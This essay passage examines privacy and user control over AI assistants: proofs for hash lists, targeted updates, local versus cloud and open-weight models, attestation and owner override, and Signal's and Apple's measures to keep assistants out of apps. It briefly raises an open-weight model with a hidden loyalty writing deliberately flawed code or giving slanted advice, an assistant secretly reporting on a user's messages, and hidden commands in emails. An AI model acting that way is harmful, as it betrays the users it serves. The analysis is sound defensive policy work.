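Operators also have less commercial reason to build such checks for on-device assistants. Apple had to persuade people to let their private data leave the phone for a server. An on-device assistant uses data already on the phone, which people have long trusted the operating system to handle.

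Even a professional developer may struggle to find out what an assistant does, as Signal's months of forensic work on Android and iOS showed. In November 2026 Whittaker asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for technical specifications and an easy way for developers to keep assistants out of their apps. Whittaker also argued that secure servers are only a partial solution, because the companies that run them still decide how much privacy users get.

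Records from the operator can help, but only if users can interpret them. EFF welcomed Google's history of Gemini activity as a way to see what the company collects. But Ben cannot tell from an entry such as "Prompted a Communications query" which messages Gemini read or where it sent them.

### Verifying a secret hash list

Researchers have proposed a stronger kind of check for scanners that match photos against a secret list of hashes. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed cryptographic protocols for three public checks:

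- Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and users can verify the certification.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users eventually learn if the system has wrongly matched one of their images.

The proof of absence would help against the attack that Abelson and colleagues described, in which an altered abuse image has the same hash as a protest photo. If protesters asked for proof that their photo's hash was absent, an honest proof would be impossible, but they would have to know which photo to ask about.

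Certification would make it harder for an operator to change the list secretly, and notification would give wrongly flagged users a chance to object. Scheffler and colleagues describe the protocols as practical and compatible with existing designs, but acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether the list and the software deserve trust.

An assistant that takes free-form questions has no comparable list. A list of hashes fixes the targets until someone changes it, but each question can give the assistant a different target. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word sequences. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many possible questions to certify one by one.

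Certifying the model would not solve this, because the same weights are used for every question. An operator also cannot prove that the model is unable to recognise a protest, since users may want it to find their own protest photos. It is also unclear when the system should notify someone of a mistake, because whether Ben "seems dissatisfied with the government" has no definite answer, unlike whether a photo shows illegal abuse.

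An operator could publish every standing instruction it gives the assistant and design the software to reject any others. This would expose an instruction to look for dissidents. It would be less effective against an innocent-looking request if the answer went to separate software that compared it with a watchlist. An inspector would therefore also need to know where the assistant's answers went.

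### An update for one person

All these checks become harder if an operator treats one user differently. A phone normally accepts an update if its maker has signed it, and the maker can sign a special version for one phone. The 2016 court order in the FBI's dispute with Apple called for software that included the identifier of one iPhone so that it would not run on any other.

Researchers who examine their own phones are unlikely to find an alteration made to only a few devices. If an operator has altered one phone in a million and 1,000 researchers each inspect a phone chosen at random, the chance that any of them has an altered one is about 0.1%. The odds are better if researchers check the phones of likely targets, as groups that look for spyware on journalists' phones do, but most people don't have access to that help.

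Binary transparency would change this if phones refused any software missing from the public log. The operator would have to log the special version, and any observer could notice the unexplained entry. This protection works only if phones enforce the rule and observers can obtain and examine the logged software.

An operator could avoid an odd entry by sending everyone the same update, containing code that activates only for one person. Attackers used this method in 2018, when they broke into the update system of the computer maker ASUS. They sent out malicious updates with genuine ASUS signatures, and researchers at Kaspersky estimated that these reached over a million computers. The malware carried a list of about 600 hardware addresses and began its next stage only on machines with those addresses. The attackers had sent the code so widely that outsiders had many copies to find, and Kaspersky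 discovered the operation in January 2019, months after it began.

Routine updates would also deliver a scanner's list of targets to people's phones. Abelson and colleagues describe hash lists arriving through channels such as Windows Update. An assistant might not need an update, since its operator could send a new instruction from a server to one account. Private Cloud Compute makes this kind of targeting difficult by hiding who sent a request, but the assistant on Ben's phone can access information that identifies him.

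To close this gap, an operator could log instructions and settings along with the software, and have the phone reject anything not in the log. Companies often test features on small groups and vary them by country, so the log would contain many harmless differences for observers to sort through. An operator under a secret capability notice might be unable to explain a suspicious entry, but anyone could still see it and investigate.

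## Whether local models give users more control or less

A public log can show people which software their devices run, but it doesn't let them turn that software off or replace it. User sovereignty includes the power to see what a device does, and to refuse, inspect, change and leave it. Companies often promote on-phone models as the private choice, while critics of client-side scanning worry most about software on the phone. Both have a point, because moving a model onto the device strengthens some of these powers and weakens others.

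### Five powers and four arrangements

Applied to an AI assistant, the five powers are:

- seeing when the assistant reads something and where the data goes
- refusing to let it into an app or use a function, and having that choice last
- inspecting the software and the model, or having someone else do so
- changing its instructions, replacing its model or rejecting an update
- leaving for another assistant without giving up the phone or years of messages

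How much control users have depends on where the model runs and who controls the system around it. In an ordinary cloud, the operator can read the requests on its servers. Moxie Marlinspike, who built Signal, says that a conversation with a chatbot hosted this way feels private but is really "a huge group chat with many, many more people" (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). He objects that companies score what users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers, and he would rather the companies monitored the models. He also runs Confer, a competing service whose chats, he says, only the user can read.

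In an attested cloud such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the user's device checks a signed statement about the server's software before sending anything. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that smaller providers such as Phala and Venice already sell similar services, and that OpenAI said in November it was testing one.

An operator can put a closed model on the device, as Google does for scam detection. Users can also run an open-weight model on a system they control, such as a Linux PC.

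| Power | Ordinary cloud | Attested cloud | Operator's closed model on the device | Open-weight model on the user's own system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See | The request and the answer, but not what else happens to the data | Also which software the server runs | What the operator displays, plus some network traffic | Nearly everything above the firmware, with enough expertise |
| Refuse | By sending nothing | By sending nothing | Through settings that the operator enforces | By denying the software access |
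| Inspect | Hardly at all | The server software, if the operator publishes it | Compiled programs, one version at a time | Source code and weights, though weights are hard to interpret |
| Change | Only through settings | Only through settings | Only through settings | Freely |
| Leave | Easily, but the operator may keep old conversations | Easily, with little left behind | Often only by changing phones | Easily, by loading another model |

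A closed model on the device does not clearly give users more control than an attested cloud server. A user can avoid a separate cloud chatbot by sending it nothing or deleting the account, but a built-in assistant is already where the user's messages are, and only the operator's settings keep it from reading them. The user can turn the assistant off, but the company could turn it back on, and escaping the company requires replacing the operating system or the phone. Outsiders can also inspect an attested server's published software more easily than an assistant built into an operating system.

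### The case for running the model locally

Supporters of local models can argue from three premises:

1. A company can misuse, lose or hand over only data that it can obtain.
2. A model on the device can answer many requests without sending anything to a company.
3. People will use assistants for private matters in any case.

Moving requests from a company's servers to the device can reduce what others learn. Suppose Ben makes 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year. If his phone handles 90% of them itself, the servers receive 730, so a court could order the operator to produce at most a tenth as many. The benefit is smaller if the servers would have deleted everything anyway. The requests that still reach the servers may also be the revealing ones, since a phone is more likely to send off a long medical report than a request to set a timer.

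The police could still search the phone, but they would need to get hold of it and unlock it, and Ben would probably notice. A demand to a company can cover thousands of people who never hear about it. A local model also works on a plane, during an internet shutdown or after a company closes its service.

The most detailed support for local processing comes from *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2025), by Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues at New York University and Cornell. They asked whether an assistant can process encrypted messages without breaking the guarantee of end-to-end encryption. Under their strict definition of that guarantee, an outsider must not learn anything about a message, not even its first letter or whether it contains a particular word, so a summary needs the same protection as the message itself.

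They make four recommendations:

1. Companies should not use encrypted messages to train models that other people can query, because a model may reproduce its training data.
2. Assistants should process messages on the user's device where possible. If they use a server, no third party should be able to see or use the content, and it should serve only that user's requests.
3. A messaging company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses the content by default.
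4. AI features in encrypted services should generally be off until the user opts in.

Knodel and colleagues consider local models fully compatible with end-to-end encryption. A server could offer comparable protection by computing on encrypted data, but they cite an estimate that running an average-sized language model this way would cost about $5,000 per word. Attested servers are practical, but users have to trust the hardware as well as the cryptography. De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues point out in *AI Assistants* that researchers still often find new weaknesses in such hardware. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (2026), EFF's Portnoy and Klosowski also find AI less concerning when all the computing happens on the device.

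Consent is harder to settle than where the processing happens. If Ben opts in, his assistant also receives Ana's half of the conversation. Knodel and colleagues list group consent as one difficulty, along with how users can withdraw consent and how specific their consent can be. Asking everyone in a large group before each summary would be impractical, but a messaging app could at least show when a member had enabled an assistant. The app would need the operating system's help to detect an assistant running outside it.

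### The case that local models reduce control

A server can scan only what reaches it, so people can avoid the scan by keeping a file on their own device. A scanner on the device removes that option. It can read a diary that its author never uploaded, or a message that someone typed and deleted before sending. Apple's 2021 plan to detect child sexual abuse images covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but Apple chose that limit and local processing did not require it.

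Local processing also shifts the computing and energy use of surveillance from the operator's servers to users' devices. If a phone uses five watts while answering a question for five minutes, it consumes only about 0.4 watt-hours, roughly 3% of a typical battery. An operator that used its own servers to ask one question about each of a million people every day would need about 3,500 machines of the same speed, running day and night.

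The label "on-device" may also reassure people more than it should, because it only describes where a model runs. Matthew Green's argument about surveillance concerns who is allowed to query the model. Even a local model can read a year of messages and send out a yes-or-no answer about them.

Knodel and colleagues avoid this problem by calling processing local only if it takes place entirely on the device and transmits no data from it. A scan that reports a match would not count as local, however little it sent. Companies rarely define the term so strictly, and a user can't easily tell whether an assistant meets that definition.

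Much of the disagreement comes from comparing local models with different alternatives. If a user would otherwise send the same requests to a cloud model, a local model exposes less of their life. If they would otherwise have no assistant, installing one gives its operator a reason to have software it controls read everything they have. The risk comes from combining broad access with remote control, and it remains whether the model runs on a phone or on a server. Running the model locally makes this combination somewhat safer, but also makes it easier for a company to persuade people to accept it.

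### Open-weight models as a way out

A user who runs an open-weight model and also controls the software around it is, in effect, its operator. The user decides what the model may read, writes its instructions and can cut off its network access.

Memory determines who can run such a model. Each parameter typically takes two bytes, but people often compress models to about half a byte per parameter, which somewhat reduces their quality. The table shows the memory that the compressed weights alone would need.

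| Size of model | Memory for the weights | Where it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 1.5 gigabytes | A recent phone |
| 30 billion | 15 gigabytes | A laptop with 24 to 32 gigabytes |
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | A powerful workstation |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | A server, or several linked machines |

Apple's main on-device model had about three billion parameters in 2025, according to Knodel and colleagues. The strongest open-weight models are much larger, and few people have a machine that can run them. In late 2026, these models trail the best closed models by some months, and models that fit on an ordinary laptop are further behind.

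This gap matters less for simple tasks, such as finding an email about the boiler or summarising a chat. Booking a trip across five apps is harder, and a weaker model is more likely to make an expensive mistake.

Giving a local model access to personal data is often harder than running it. Free programs let people without much expertise chat with an open-weight model on a laptop. Connecting it to messages, photos and a calendar takes more work, and the user then has to install security updates and guard against hidden commands in emails. An iPhone owner can install an app with an open-weight model, but iOS doesn't let that app read other apps' messages. Only Apple can give an assistant the access that Siri AI has, so the fourth arrangement is available mainly on PCs and on some Android phones where the owner can install another operating system.

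Renting an attested server is a compromise for people without a powerful computer. They can choose an open-weight model and check the server's software before sending a prompt. However, Miller describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets into prompts to see whether anyone would use them. Someone used them, and OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which offers only attested private inference. This doesn't show that the protected hardware failed, since data can leak from other parts of a service, but users have to check more than the hardware.

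#### Doubts about the model's origin

Users of an open-weight model usually have to trust a developer they know little about. Many of the best models come from Chinese companies, and some users will worry about the Chinese government's influence on them, just as others worry about the US government's influence on American companies. Publishing the weights lets outsiders look for a hidden loyalty, but current audits can't rule one out.

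Controlling the software around the model limits the damage it can do. If the model has no network access, it can't report on Ben, no matter who trained it. It could still give slanted advice or write code with a deliberate flaw. An assistant that books tables needs some internet access, so Ben might restrict it to certain services and approve each message himself. That would protect him better than an audit, though he would probably tire of approving messages.

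#### Closed firmware

Even a PC running open software normally depends on closed firmware. Most Intel computers contain a separate processor, the Management Engine, which runs its own code beneath the operating system. In 2017 Intel disclosed a flaw in a remote-management feature running on that processor. The flaw could let attackers take over some business PCs without a valid password. Phone modems, which run their manufacturers' code, are a similar weak point. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, also relies on firmware from Google and its suppliers.

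Nobody has shown that these manufacturers use firmware to read people's messages. Firmware is also less convenient for surveillance than an assistant, because it has no built-in way to search a person's conversations and answer questions about them. Replacing a closed assistant therefore removes the easiest means of surveillance, but not all of them.

#### Other people's devices

Running a local model doesn't protect the copies of a user's messages that other people hold. If each recipient of a message independently has a chance *p* of using an assistant that reads it, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 20%, that chance rises from 20% with one recipient to 89% with ten. In reality the chances aren't independent, since friends often use the same kind of phone, but messages to larger groups are still more exposed.

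Nabil Benamar, in CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, stresses that the sender can't know when this happens. Benamar wants assistants to be off by default, and gives a contrary example from July 2025, when Google switched on Gemini's access to WhatsApp for Android users. Many of them found out only through an email.

A remedy that only experts use could also draw attention to them. Knodel and colleagues note that encrypted messaging protects people partly because it is so common that using it attracts no attention. Running their own assistants could single out journalists and activists if almost nobody else did it. Better defaults on ordinary phones would protect them too, along with everyone who writes to them.

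### Attestation for and against the owner

Other companies' software may reject a phone if its owner has replaced the operating system. Remote attestation, which can help an owner check a device, can also help a company find out what the owner has changed.

Checks on a phone's software can help its owner or limit the owner's choice of operating system. The developers of GrapheneOS, an operating system based on Android, offer an app called Auditor that lets an owner use a second phone to verify that the first is running unmodified software. But some banking apps use a Google service to check whether a phone has a version of Android that Google has certified, and they refuse to run on GrapheneOS. An owner who installed GrapheneOS to avoid a built-in assistant could lose access to the bank's app.

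A government could use the same technique to make scanning hard to escape, by requiring messaging services to accept only phones that attest to running an approved scanner. Ben could own his phone and know how to remove the scanner, but he would be unable to message anyone if he did.

In 2003, when PC makers were introducing attestation chips, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation proposed a remedy called "owner override". Schoen argued in *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* that owners needed to detect changes others made to their computers, but should be free to conceal their own. Owner override would let a person physically at the computer have the chip sign a false description of its software. Remote malware could not do this, so the owner could still detect tampering. A website or film company could no longer use attestation to dictate which software people ran, because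 it could not tell whether the owner had overridden the description.

The industry did not adopt the proposal. Banks would object that fraudsters could also hide changes to a phone, and game companies would object that cheaters could do the same. These are real drawbacks, although a bank can look for suspicious payments without controlling the customer's operating system.

Owner override would also be harmful if it applied to every machine. Apple owns the servers in Private Cloud Compute, so an override there would let Apple falsify the reports that phones use to verify them. It makes more sense to give the override only to people whose own data is on the device.

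That rule still leaves a conflict between Ana and Ben. Ana might like proof that Ben's phone keeps assistants out of their chat, but with an override he could give her false proof. Without one, she would have better evidence about his software, but companies could demand the same evidence from both of them. Either way, Ben could photograph the screen with another phone. Attestation can't make him trustworthy, so it seems a poor reason for him to give up control of his own device.

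### Signal's block on screen capture

Most people will keep the operating system they have, so app developers have tried to protect messages within it. In May 2025, Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default to keep messages out of Microsoft's Recall. On 20 November 2026, Whittaker announced similar measures for phones.

On iOS 27, Signal's Block Siri AI setting, which is on by default, blocks screenshots in the app and in the previews that appear when someone switches between apps. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls the update a useful new barrier. The setting also stops users from taking their own screenshots, for instance to keep a record of a threat. They can pause the protection for ten minutes, according to Levytam (2026) in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default*.

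Signal's Android app turns on its screenshot block when it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), by the anoni.net community, explains why the app doesn't always block screenshots. On many Android phones other than Google's Pixels, Signal can't reliably detect screenshot attempts, so blocked screenshots would fail without any explanation. A prompt lets users turn the protection off again, and the prompt doesn't reappear for 90 days. Users who don't want to depend on the detection can turn the block on themselves.

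The Mac app has no such protection because Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots on macOS. The system protects only against continuous recording, and most agents take single screenshots. Signal advises Mac users to exclude the app in Siri's settings instead.

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete even where it works, because an agent might read messages from the device's files. The remedy also depends on the operating system to enforce the block, so it offers little protection against an operator determined to read the messages. Signal can't guarantee the protection for a whole group conversation, because any member can turn it off or use a Mac.

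Signal therefore makes two demands of Apple, Google and Microsoft:

1. Developers should have a simple, documented way to keep AI out of their apps. It should cover the screen, files, notifications and other routes, without damaging the app's main functions.
2. The companies should publish better documentation and technical specifications of how their agents access and process data.

The second demand, for openness about what an assistant reads, is easy to support because secrecy does little for users. The first, to let developers block assistants, needs a safeguard. A developer could block assistants to protect messages, but also to make people look at advertisements or stop them from comparing prices. A blind person might also rely on an assistant to describe an app that doesn't support screen readers. Users should therefore be able to turn off the block, as Signal already allows. This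 follows the same principle as owner override and has the same drawback for the other people in the conversation.

Signal also wants tools to block agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse. Smalley (2026), in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems*, mentions recent reports that Muse had accessed Signal conversations. Blocking such agents is difficult because many of them use accessibility permissions, and a crude block would also shut out the people those permissions are meant for.

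### Excluding apps from Siri AI

Apple's most important concession so far is the Excluded Apps setting, which it added in iOS 27.2 in October 2026. EFF had asked for a simple way to keep the operating system's AI out of an app, even if that meant users lost some features. Before iOS 27.2, an iPhone user had to change several settings for each app or turn Siri AI off altogether. Neither users nor developers could keep Onscreen Awareness out of a particular app.

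With the new setting, Siri AI can't read an excluded app's content or answer questions about it on the screen. If someone excludes Messages, Siri AI can no longer read messages aloud or reply to them. *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* reports that EFF takes these losses as a sign that the setting works. They are good evidence that the assistant's ordinary functions have lost access, but another part of the system could still be reading the app.

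Google's controls remain less precise because Gemini's notification and screen settings apply to all apps at once. Turning off automatic screen reading also doesn't affect questions a user manually asks about the screen, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits*.

Exclusion puts the burden on users, who have to know the setting exists and decide which apps are sensitive. EFF argues that AI built into a device should never have access to encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. Reversing the default this way would also protect people who never open the settings. Users would still have no say over the settings of the person they are talking to, but that person would be less likely to expose the chat by accident.

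EFF also wants Apple to offer a mode that uses only on-device AI. Samsung has shown that this is possible, since Knodel and colleagues found that Galaxy AI users could turn off the cloud features and keep the local ones. With such a mode, an iPhone user could search old messages without wondering whether the request had gone to a server, and outsiders could test the claim that AI requests stay on the phone.

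The companies have said little in public about Signal's demands. Apple did not immediately respond to Smalley, and Google and Microsoft declined to comment. Whittaker is still "cautiously optimistic" because some of the operating system companies, including Apple and Google, are discussing the matter with Signal. Apple's new exclusion setting suggests that public pressure can work, but it leaves the choice to users, while Signal is asking for a setting that lets developers choose for everyone who uses their app.

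### What users would give up

People who refuse an assistant give up its help. Apple (2026) gives the examples of finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Gemini can already order food and book rides through other companies' Android apps (Keverenge, 2026, *Signal is blocking screenshots*). An assistant that saved someone five minutes a day would save them about 30 hours a year. The benefit can be far greater for someone who can't see the screen or use their hands. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, accepts that the new Siri is much more powerful and arguably more useful.

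But users can accept some of this without accepting all of it. Someone who excludes Signal and a health app loses only a small part of Siri AI's usefulness, and can still ask it for the hotel number. Many of the most common tasks, such as searching messages or summarising a conversation, need no outside service and could run on a modest local model. Ordering food does require contacting a restaurant, but an assistant can do that without reading the user's private messages.

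The hardest cases are tasks that need data from several apps at once, such as planning a party from a group chat, a calendar and a contact list. The user can't remove the risk without losing the function, and people will reasonably differ on whether the help is worth it. A journalist with confidential sources has much more to lose than someone who mostly discusses football. The sources have even more to lose, but they can't choose the settings on the journalist's phone.
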